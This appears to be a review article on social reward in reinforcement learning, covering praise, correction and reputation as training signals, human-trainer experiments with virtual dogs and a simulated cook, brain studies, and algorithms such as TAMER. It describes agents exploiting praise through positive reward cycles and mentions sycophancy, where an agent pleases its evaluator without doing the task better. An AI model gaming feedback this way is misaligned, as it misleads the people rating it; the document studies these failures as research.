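# Social reward in reinforcement-learning agents: praise, correction and reputation alongside task reward

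## Rewards from the environment and signals from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a score, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more reward. The reward usually comes from the environment or from a rule that a designer wrote, such as points in a game or a penalty each time a robot hits a wall. People mostly teach in other ways. They praise, scold, correct and complain, and they form opinions of one another that they act on later. Since at least 2001, researchers have tried to build agents that learn from such responses. Some treat praise as one more reward, while others hold that an agent should handle it differently because it comes from someone with goals, beliefs and a view of the learner.

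Task reward is the number the environment or designer gives for performance on the task. A social signal is any response from another agent that relates to the learner's behaviour.

### How the agent learns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Researchers formalise this loop as a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the loop with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari video game that is hard for learning agents because points are rare.

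| Term | Formula | Example in the game |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t$ | The image on the screen at step $t$ |
| Action | $a_t$ | Jump |
| Policy | $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ | Jump nine times in ten when a skull is close |
| Reward | $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The points that the game adds at this step |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$, from 0 to 1; a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its size | With $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 points fifty steps away count as about 60 |
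| Value of a state | $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid s_0 = s\right]$ | The discounted points that the player can expect from this spot onward |
| Value of an action | $Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$ | The same total if the player jumps now and then plays as usual |
| Advantage | $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ | How much better jumping is than what the player does here on average |

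Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action. Suppose jumping over the skull is worth 60 points and standing still is worth 20. For a beginner that jumps half the time, the state is worth 40, so jumping has an advantage of +20. Once the agent always jumps, the state is worth 60 and the advantage of jumping is zero, even though the game still gives the same reward for the jump.

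An algorithm can use these quantities in two main ways. It can estimate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest value, or it can adjust the policy directly, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Much of the argument about praise depends on the difference between reward and value, which are easy to confuse. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain it with honey. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, while a learner comes to value opening the jar only because honey follows. If the grocer stops selling honey, the walk to the shop loses its value, although honey tastes as good as ever. Values also have to be consistent with one another, but rewards do not. It makes no sense to value opening the jar highly and reaching into it not at all, whereas a person can love ice cream and feel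 sick after eating it.

### What people's responses carry

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, distinguish feedback on how well an agent is doing from feedback on what it should do. A thumbs-up is evaluative feedback, the first kind, and doesn't show a chatbot what to write instead. Someone who pushes a robot's arm onto a better path, or names a better action, gives a correction. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, add descriptions, such as general rules. The owner of a household robot might say they dislike how it cleaned a table, ask it to use another cleaner, or say that wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner. Such a rule works as a correction when the owner states it after the robot makes a mistake.

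An agent's reputation is what other agents believe about it based on its past behaviour. Observers form these beliefs and pass them on to others who did not see the behaviour. The agent experiences the effects only later, when others trust, help or avoid it. The beliefs can concern motives as well as actions. Ho and colleagues suggest, for example, that people may trust a child more if they conclude that she enjoys sharing for its own sake.

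Many social signals are unintended. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi pick up passengers (+6), hit roadblocks (−1) and run into parked cars (−5). The viewers knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that an agent might learn from them. The six authors then watched the films, with the objects in the game disguised, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. Five of the six did better than chance on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin. The faces did hold information, but most of the authors could not read it reliably. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Silence is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cederborg and others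 in which the trainers' instructions changed what their silence meant, so the agent had to interpret it differently.

A user's written reply to a chatbot often contains several kinds of information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who demands a YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint contains both a verdict on the answer and a remedy, even though the user gave no rating. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a training system for language-model agents, turns such verdicts into one score for the whole answer and such remedies into a directive signal for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, go further and split a message into its parts before the model learns from it. Their example is a reply that contains a factual correction, a length limit, a wish for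 an analogy from the kitchen and an unrelated request for a poem. Every good answer to the original question must respect the correction and the limit, but the analogy is only one acceptable choice among many, and the poem is irrelevant to the answer.

### Five differences from task reward

A person who gives a social signal has goals of their own, whereas a game adds points whenever a condition in its code holds. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a father scolds his daughter for hoarding her toys. He may hope that she will discover how sharing leads to friendship, or that she will come to like sharing itself, but he would scold her the same way in either case. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which concerns fitting a language model to an individual user, treats the user's satisfaction as a quantity that the model can never observe. Users who comment on an answer are, on average, trying to get a more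 satisfying one, but some follow-ups only continue the task, and users change their minds about what they want. To avoid this problem, Cui and colleagues paid their viewers in proportion to the taxi's earnings, so that the viewers would want what the task reward measured.

Praise is also a comment on behaviour, whereas task reward reflects what happened in the world. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) interpret positive feedback as roughly "that was good". An agent that treats praise as reward to be maximised can fall into a positive reward cycle, in which it collects praise indefinitely without finishing the task. For example, if a trainer feeds a pigeon for each step towards a button, the pigeon can get more food by repeatedly stepping away and back. People also respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging.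 The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 further choices before feedback on any one of them arrived.

Teachers' praise depends on how good the learner already is. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, rating each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a safe but roundabout route, and some took the shortest permitted route. In the third and last round, every dog took the roundabout route. The first step of that round received a mean rating of 9.8 from people whose dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 from those whose dog had already taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the shortest permitted one.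 Individual ratings varied widely, and the last group was no harsher than the second, so the results don't show that ratings fall steadily as the dog's earlier behaviour improves. They do show that, on average, people approved of the same step when it was an improvement and disapproved when it was not. Task reward can't capture this difference, because it depends on the step itself, which was the same for every dog. Advantage can, because it compares an action with what the learner usually does, so a middling action has a positive advantage for a learner that usually does worse and a negative one for a learner that usually does better.

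Social signals stop when the person leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, trained an agent on a five-by-five grid where a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 each time it reached a green square. The environment itself gave only a penalty of 0.045 for every step forward. The caregiver left halfway through training, after 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each, and the agent's performance quickly fell to zero. The design made this more or less inevitable, because without the caregiver the agent was penalised for moving forward and never rewarded. An agent that stands still under these conditions is maximising its reward correctly, but it has lost everything the caregiver taught it.

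Finally, people make mistakes, and the learner can influence how they give feedback. Most methods assume that a teacher's errors are random, but Lindner and El-Assady argue that people are biased, differ in personality and expertise, and change during the interaction as they learn or tire. Zhang and colleagues describe one method that represents the teacher's reliability as a single number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for never making a mistake. They also report that some trainers mostly reward and others mostly punish, and that the agent's responses can affect which strategy a trainer adopts. An agent with this influence may raise its ratings by pleasing the evaluator without doing the task any better, a failure known as sycophancy.

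Each difference suggests a change to some part of the agent:

| Difference | Part of the agent | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The person has goals | Reward | Infer what the person wants and adopt it as a reward |
| The signal comments on behaviour | Value estimate | Read praise as evidence of an action's value |
| It depends on the learner's level | Policy update | Put praise where the algorithm would use the advantage |
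| It stops when the person leaves | Memory | Store past praise, or a learned prediction of it, for later use |
| The person can err or give way to influence | Model of the evaluator | Estimate how far to trust each signal |

### The plain alternative: one sum

A designer can skip these changes to the agent, convert every signal to a number and add it to the task reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner write the sum as $U = R_e + R_s$, where $R_e$ is the reward from the environment and $R_s$ the social reward. Metz and colleagues describe the conversion as a translation function that takes the raw signal, such as a slider position, a remark or a grimace, and returns a number and the stretch of behaviour it applies to. For remarks, a program can do this by classifying their tone as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The agent then learns from the combined reward by ordinary reinforcement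 learning.

There are good reasons to treat people's signals as ordinary rewards. Ho and colleagues reject this view but lay out the case for it. Animals from sea slugs to chimpanzees learn from reward and punishment, and brain imaging finds that people process material and social rewards in similar regions, so the simplest guess is that criticism teaches in the same way as a prick from a thorn. In robotics, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) turned people's brain responses into a continuous reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did far better than with an occasional task reward, and about as well as with a frequent one. This was only one simulated task, but designers otherwise have to write detailed rewards by hand for tasks of this kind.

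Agents may not need special machinery to become social. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023), a virtual infant rewarded only for novelty or uncertainty kept engaging its caregiver, because a responsive caregiver makes more things happen. This finding concerns seeking interaction, not learning from a caregiver's judgements. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes how *OpenClaw-RL* trains one policy in one loop on user replies, software tool output and screen changes. It has no separate channel for people, although it keeps the directive signal alongside the score.

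Extracting more than a number from feedback does not always help. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether a language model learns more when it gets the content of a user's feedback as well as whether it is positive or negative. The content helped on a benchmark of short, human-designed test questions, but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

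Researchers still disagree about whether a single number is enough to represent a trainer's feedback, but both sides can agree that it should work when the trainer always gives the same act the same rating and wants the agent to maximise the total. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that the ratings are then a reward function and standard algorithms apply. An experiment by Pilarski and others, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, fits that condition. The trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5, and the agent counted silence as zero. The agent learned useful policies while the feedback was consistent, and worse ones as it became less consistent.

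## How people give and respond to praise

Adding praise to the task reward works if trainers give praise the way a game awards points. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving people a reward channel and observing how they use it. Others have studied whether praise affects the people who receive it the way money does.

### Training a simulated cook

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot could turn left or right, pick objects up, put them down and use one object on another. It had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven gave the robot a reward of −1 and sent it back to the start.

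Trainers used the mouse to send the robot any reward from −1 to +1 while it worked. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about that object, but the algorithm treated every message as an ordinary reward. The instructions said that trainers could give feedback but not tell the robot what to do. Trainers earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could bake alone afterwards, and all but one succeeded.

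The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every state and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Thomaz and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and the discount factor to 0.75. The rule credits each reward to the action the robot has just taken.

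Many trainers were thinking about the robot's next action rather than its last one. When the robot faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 sent rewards about an empty bowl or tray still on it. These rewards can't have been praise for progress, because no step of the recipe produces an empty bowl on a shelf. In interviews, many said they had been pointing to the object they wanted the robot to use. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the one the robot had last used. Such guidance can teach the wrong thing. If all value estimates start at zero and the robot has just turned towards the shelf, a reward of +1 for the bowl raises the value of turning to 0.3 and leaves the value of picking up the bowl at zero.

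Trainers also gave more reward than punishment, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Most people already favored reward in the first quarter of training, before the robot was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because the robot seemed to ignore it. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

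Trainers changed their habits as they worked out how the robot learned. The researchers had expected feedback to decline as the novelty faded, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Trainers said they had realised that their feedback was helping even when the robot did not react immediately. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. Adapting in this way is sensible for a teacher, but Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

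The sample was small, and a software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people. Being able to click on objects may also have encouraged people to point. Even so, the rewards for empty bowls are hard to explain as anything but guidance, and people gave them despite instructions to send only feedback.

### Incentive or message

Parents who give a toddler a sticker for using the toilet may expect the child to want another sticker, and may also expect the child to conclude that using the toilet was the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task in which these two expectations call for different feedback. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed those experiments and added several more.

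The task is to train a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should reach a house in the top right by walking up twice and right twice, keeping off the four garden tiles at the bottom right. A dog that treats feedback as an incentive takes it as its reward and chooses the actions with the highest value. A dog that treats feedback as a message tries to infer the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher has in mind from the history of the lessons, $h_t$:

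$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $f_i$ is the teacher's feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The dog starts with a belief about which policies the teacher might want, $P(\pi^*)$. Each piece of feedback makes some policies more likely and others less likely, because a teacher tends to reward actions that match the target policy and punish those that don't.

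Suppose the teacher gives +0.5 for every correct step and −0.5 for every wrong one. A dog that treats this feedback as a message about which steps are correct learns the route, but a dog that tries to maximize its total reward can do better by walking in a loop. It goes up, up and right, then down through two garden tiles and left onto the starting tile. The teacher scolds it for the two steps into garden tiles and praises it for the other four, including the one that takes it out of the garden. Each lap earns a net +1 and can be repeated, so the loop is a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thinks of feedback as an incentive can remove the cycle by rewarding the middle steps less or punishing the detour more, but a teacher who thinks of it as a message has no reason to do either.

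The lap appeals only to a dog that cares enough about later rewards, so the researchers asked participants what a dog would prefer. Of 39 people, 35 thought it would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing. Most of those who rewarded the lap were therefore not assuming that dogs care only about immediate rewards.

| Experiment | People | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 different dogs, each taking one step | 36 people rewarded at least one cycle; the six-step lap earned +1.20 on average |
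| 1b | 80 | The same dogs | 36 of 40 people rewarded a cycle with treats, rubs, taps and shocks; 35 of 40 did so with praise and scolding |
| 2a | 37 | One dog that improved on a fixed schedule, with two perfect days | The lap earned +0.67 on average |
| 2b | 41 | The same, with seven perfect days | The lap earned +0.19 on average, not reliably above zero |
| 3a, 3b, 3c | 540 | Dogs or a child that learned from the feedback | People could teach the whole task to learners that read messages, but mostly not to learners that collected rewards |

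Experiment 1b is the most relevant to praise. Its participants used words and biscuits in the same way, rather than using words as messages and biscuits as incentives.

The second pair of experiments fits the incentive view better. Teachers lowered their rewards as the dog improved, and after seven perfect days the lap no longer reliably earned a net positive reward. Some teachers seemed to be weaning the dog off rewards, but they did so slowly and on average still rewarded each correct step at the end. Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher worried about the lap could easily have removed its net reward much sooner. The decline also fits the idea that feedback depends on what the learner already does, which the next section discusses.

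In the third set of experiments, the learners responded to what people did. In each of the three experiments, 180 people each trained one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two inferred the teacher's target. In one experiment, the learner was a simulated four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and people could only praise him, scold him or do nothing. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers then tended to walk around on it collecting praise without going into the house.

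Teachers did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps when algorithms exploited them. In the first of these experiments, they gave slightly more of these rewards to the algorithms that planned ahead using a map of the grid, which were among the best at exploiting them. Simulated teachers who rewarded only reaching the house, and punished wandering, could train all six algorithms in the same number of days, so the task itself was not too hard. In general, people were worse at training the algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

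These results are strong evidence against the idea that people use feedback purely as an incentive, but they only partly fit the message account. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in Experiment 1a by their feedback, only 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Neither hypothesis predicted this. These people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest, or they may have assumed that it could tell the path from the garden.

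A virtual dog is also easier to trap in a cycle than a real one, because it didn't get tired or need to go indoors, and teachers gave up nothing by giving it treats. Ho and colleagues note that real children and dogs are good at maximising rewards, so either people are bad at teaching them this way or the learners take the feedback as a message. They favour the second explanation, but their experiments tested teachers, and they leave open whether real children learn to exploit their parents' praise.

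In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho (2015) found no sign in Experiment 1 that dog owners or parents taught differently from anyone else. In Experiment 2b, however, the 16 people who had trained dogs reduced their rewards more consistently after the dog had mastered the task than the 25 who had not. The groups were small and Ho made many comparisons, so this is only a hint that practice teaches people to phase out rewards.

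### Praise and money in the brain

Brain scans suggest that people respond to praise partly as they do to money. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people in experiments with both kinds of reward. Gaining a good reputation activated the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, and the active areas overlapped with those for money. They took this as support for a "common neural currency", a single scale on which the brain can compare different rewards. Saxe and Haushofer (2008), in *For Love or Money*, pointed to a paper by Zink and others in the same journal issue as the first. Together, the two papers extended the idea to status as well as praise.

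Other social rewards also activate brain regions that respond to money. The review *How social cognition can inform social decision making* gives the examples of looking at smiling faces, which Lin, Adolphs and Rangel studied, and winning approval by donating money in front of others. In *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a study of psychosis, social and monetary incentives activated an overlapping network that included the lower part of the striatum.

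The overlap is not always so clear. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* reports that the upper part of the striatum was active while people waited for either kind of reward, but that brain activity differed somewhat once they received it. In *Your smile won't affect me*, the lower striatum responded when people anticipated a happy face but not when they anticipated money. That response covered only five voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. The participants had also rated the faces as more rewarding than the pictures of wallets that stood for money, so the difference may have reflected how rewarding the pictures were rather than the type of reward. Even a clear overlap is limited evidence, because each voxel contains a great many neurons, and different ones could be responding to praise and to money.

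If people value praise and money on the same scale, the two should teach simple choices about equally well. An online experiment published in 2023 tested this with 305 people, who repeatedly chose between two responses, one of which brought a reward more often. A group of 75 saw a star and information about their gains. Three other groups of 73 to 82 people saw verbal praise, an attractive happy face or a picture of a thumbs-up. All four groups came to prefer the response that paid off more often, and the type of feedback did not affect how strong the preference was. A Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, supported this conclusion.

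However, Lin, Adolphs and Rangel (2012) found in *Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism* that people with autism had more difficulty learning from social rewards than from monetary ones. Participants used cartoon slot machines that differed in how often they gave good, neutral and bad outcomes. In the monetary version, they won a dollar, lost one or stayed level. In the social version, they saw a happy, angry or neutral face and heard a matching word. Psychologists often treat weak interest in social rewards and difficulty in reading other minds as rival explanations of autism. Ho and colleagues suggest that the two may be connected, because praise may motivate people only when they can work out what it means.

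Tasks like these reveal little about whether a learner treats praise as an incentive or as a message. Someone who makes a single choice and sees a smile has reason to make the same choice again, whether they want another smile or take the smile to mean they were right. Ho and colleagues argue that the two interpretations can lead to different behavior only in tasks with several steps, where the learner can return to an earlier position and collect the same reward twice. The slot-machine tasks and the online experiment therefore support a shared scale for social and material rewards, but they don't show that people learn from both in the same way.

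### Learning about other people

Scientists usually model this kind of learning with prediction errors. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* introduces the basic rule, in which an expectation $V$ shifts towards the outcome $r$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between them:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(r_t - V_t)$$

Someone with a learning rate of 0.1 who expects 40 points and receives 60 will expect 42 next time. The rule works for anything a person can predict, including another person's behaviour. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes errors in predicting what another person will do and what reward they will get, as well as errors in predicting one's own rewards.

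A learner who receives advice has to predict how rewarding each option will be and judge how far to trust the adviser. Behrens and colleagues found in 2008 that people learn about both in parallel. Later research suggests that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is involved. According to the review *Seven computations of the social brain*, one part of this region, the gyrus, helps people evaluate others' behaviour and motivation, while another, the sulcus, responds to a person's own rewards and prediction errors. But researchers have also linked both parts to the value of rewards for oneself.

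The review also describes an experiment on rhesus monkeys with damage to the whole anterior cingulate cortex. The damage disrupted their learning of which stimuli rewarded others, but they could still learn which ones rewarded themselves and remember what they had learned before. This shows that the first kind of learning depends on the region and the second does not, whereas a brain scan can only show that a region is active during learning. However, the monkeys were learning about rewards that others received, not learning from others' approval.

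Social information does not always get an estimate of its own. Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, gave people advice once, before they started learning which options paid best. The advice influenced their choices long afterwards. The model that best explained this added a bonus to the outcomes of the recommended option, so that the update became

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(r_t + b - V_t)$$

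where $b$ is the bonus. The obvious alternative is that advice merely raises the learner's initial expectations. With a learning rate of 0.3, though, ten tries would shrink such a head start to about 3% of its original size. A bonus returns each time the person chooses the recommended option, so its influence lasts. In computer simulations, learners with the bonus also collected more reward than learners with the head start.

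This is close to the plain sum that some designers use for artificial agents, and here it describes people well. The drawback is that the recommended option still looks better than it is by $b$, however much experience the learner gathers. That does little harm when advisers are usually right, but a learner who also tracked the adviser's record could reduce the bonus when the adviser was wrong.

### How people interpret praise

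How people respond to praise also depends on whether they think the speaker knows their ability. Ho and colleagues describe a series of studies by Meyer and others on the praise and criticism paradox. When learners believed that a teacher did not know their ability, they took praise as good news and criticism as bad. When they believed that the teacher did know, the pattern reversed. This may be because praise from someone who knows you well can suggest that they expected little, while criticism suggests that they think you can do better. A fixed reward value for "well done" can't produce this reversal, because the words are the same in both cases. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their message model can't either, unless the learner also considers what the teacher believes about the learner's competence.

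Punishment appears to work similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that makes its point to be as effective as a harmful one. If punishment worked only by causing harm, a harmless one should do very little. This result is about people's expectations, so it is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour. It also fits experiments on revenge that Ho and colleagues cite, in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender signalled that they had understood the message.

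Rewards can also affect how much people want to do an activity. Deci, Koestner and Ryan reviewed experiments on this question in 1999. Education research has found that rewards from a teacher can reduce a learner's intrinsic motivation, their willingness to do something for its own sake. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the research, positive feedback reduces motivation when learners see it as an attempt to control them, and increases it when they see it as a sign that they are competent. These two interpretations roughly match the incentive and message interpretations of the dog experiments.

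An agent that simply adds praise to its task reward does not show this effect. Praise raises the total reward, and the task itself stays just as rewarding even when the praise seems controlling. Whether that is a defect depends on the agent's purpose. The designer of a cleaning robot may not want praise to make cleaning less rewarding for it, but a designer who wants to predict how children respond to praise needs a model that includes the effect.

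### One scale, several ways of learning

The brain scans and the evidence on interpretation are compatible because they concern different stages of learning, although the scans may seem to support the view that praise is just another reward and the evidence on interpretation may seem to refute it. Ho and colleagues distinguish how the brain represents reward from how a person learns about it. A person can learn directly from food and money but has to work out what praise implies. The brain could then store that conclusion in the same form as anything else it has learned about reward. Ho and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it.

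Advice provides a simple example. Suppose a player has to choose between two boxes, exactly one of which contains a dollar. From experience, the player thinks that the dollar is in the left box 60% of the time. An adviser who has been right 80% of the time recommends the right box. If the adviser's mistakes are random, the two estimates combine as follows:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73$$

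The right box is now worth about 73 cents to the player and the left box about 27. If the adviser had been right only half the time, the recommendation would carry no information and the right box would be worth 40 cents. The player must keep separate records of the boxes and the adviser and update them from different evidence, but can still compare the choices on one scale. The prize could be someone's approval instead of a dollar, if the player knew how much they valued it.

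Praise may depend on this shared scale to convey its meaning. Ho and colleagues observe that if rewards and punishments were arbitrary signals, a teacher could just as well use a biscuit to mean "wrong" and a shock to mean "right". Hardly anyone would teach that way. Learners probably take praise to mean that they did well partly because praise is pleasant.

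## What praise measures: reward, value or advantage

Suppose that an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of three cells and should reach the cell at the right end. A teacher gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for a step back, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that treats these numbers as reward will never arrive. Walking to the goal takes two steps, earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and ends the episode. Pacing between the first two cells earns +1 on every other step for ever:

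$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

Pacing is a positive reward cycle, and the agent is right to choose it if the teacher's ratings are what it should maximise.

A task reward at the goal can outweigh the cycle if it is large enough. From the middle cell, finishing earns 1 plus the task reward. Stepping back earns nothing at once and 5.26 from the next step onward, which is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 now. The task reward therefore has to exceed about 3.74, or nearly four times the praise for a step. The threshold rises steeply for an agent that cares more about later reward:

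| Discount factor | Value of pacing | Value of walking to the goal | Task reward needed at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | None |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.90 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 1.99 | 48.75 |

The teacher could also scold the agent for stepping back. With a discount factor of 0.9, any penalty above 0.71 is enough. This is easy in a corridor, but a larger task has many possible loops, and the teacher must anticipate each one and respond every time. Most people who trained the virtual dogs did not do this, even when the dogs were exploiting them.

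### Praise as information about value

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that an agent that treats praise as reward misunderstands it. A teacher praises the first step towards a goal because she knows that it leads there. The agent should therefore record that the step has a high value, as if it had discovered this itself, and should not count the praise as reward. They call this reading "value feedback" and the usual one "reward feedback".

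Value feedback removes the cycle. In the corridor, the agent raises its estimate of the value of stepping forward in each cell, and it gains nothing by going back to receive the same comment again.

Whether praise measures reward or value also changes the effect of silence. Suppose a Q-learning agent counts silence as a reward of zero and has a learning rate of 0.2. If the teacher stops praising the last step before the goal, each further visit cuts the agent's estimate for that step by a fifth, and after ten visits only about 11% of it remains. If praise measures value, silence gives the agent no new information about the step, so it has no reason to change its estimate. The difference matters because people often stop giving feedback once a learner has mastered the task.

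A learner can also draw conclusions about a whole plan from one comment. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object that she knows is a butcher's knife. Because the values of successive actions have to be consistent, the toddler can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the object are bad too. A learner that only associated the scolding with nearby things would have as much reason to avoid the refrigerator as the counter or the object.

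Ho and colleagues define value as the future reward available to someone who chooses optimally. By that definition, there is little wrong with the toddler standing on the chair, because an ideal toddler would climb down. The example therefore assumes, though they don't spell this out, that the mother is responding to what this toddler is likely to do. She scolds him because she expects him to go on to the knife, so her feedback is closer to value under his current policy than under the best one.

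A learner can also use a comment to learn about actions it did not take. If a teacher rewards the best of 26 possible actions and punishes the rest, the learner can infer from one reward that the other 25 are no better. Ho and colleagues compare this to the children's game of "warmer" and "cooler". The inference is valid only if the teacher considers the alternatives when choosing the feedback, so the learner cannot draw it from an ordinary reward for one action.

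Treating feedback as reward can still be useful. Suppose a bee sting has a reward of −10 and the bees are in their hive one day in ten, so reaching into the hive has an average value of −1. A child who learns only from stings may take weeks to learn this average. A parent who gives a mild scolding every time, even when the bees are away, can teach roughly the right amount of caution on the first day. Ho and colleagues accept this use, but they consider it a roundabout way to teach value and think it gets harder as the task gets longer.

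### What value feedback demands of the learner

A learner that uses value feedback has to distinguish deliberate comments from other pleasant or unpleasant experiences. For example, classmates who laugh when a boy passes gas are probably not trying to teach him anything. Ho and colleagues suggest that people process rewards in two streams, treating deliberate comments as messages and everything else as ordinary reward. The learner must work out which goals and beliefs would explain a comment. To also adopt the teacher's tastes as its own, it needs a reward function that can change.

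Most of the evidence that children have the first two abilities comes from research on imitation. Children copy an action more exactly when the demonstrator first makes eye contact or says their name. In an experiment by Meltzoff, 18-month-olds who had watched an adult try and fail to do something did what the adult had intended, although they had never seen it done successfully. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with praise and criticism.

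They also predict that animals without these abilities will seldom teach by reward and punishment, and field research gives this some support. One researcher observed macaque mothers making a "pucker" face that might encourage their infants to walk, but infants who saw the face walked significantly more than those who did not in only one of 12 weeks. Female cowbirds are one exception, as their wing strokes lead males to repeat the song they had just sung. Ho and colleagues note that such teaching may be hard to detect in animals.

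Designers of artificial agents can avoid the first demand by giving the trainer a separate button for feedback. They still have to decide what a press of the button means, and four well-known algorithms are based on different assumptions about it.

### TAMER: predicting the rating

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", in 2009. The agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, and the trainer gives it a rating $H(s,a)$. The agent learns a function $\hat{H}$ that predicts these ratings, choosing the one whose squared errors, added up over all the feedback so far, are smallest. In the next state it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, it can do the fitting one rating at a time:

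$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[H(s,a) - \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

This is the Q-learning rule with a discount factor of zero. In the corridor, the predicted rating approaches 1 for a step forward and stays at 0 for a step back, so the agent walks to the goal.

The agent can consider only the immediate rating because a human teacher's feedback already takes the long-term consequences of each action into account, as Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) write in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*. They describe TAMER as learning $Q^*$, the value of each action under the best policy. Others, including Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, call the ratings a reward function. The agent behaves the same under either description because it picks the action with the highest rating and never adds ratings up.

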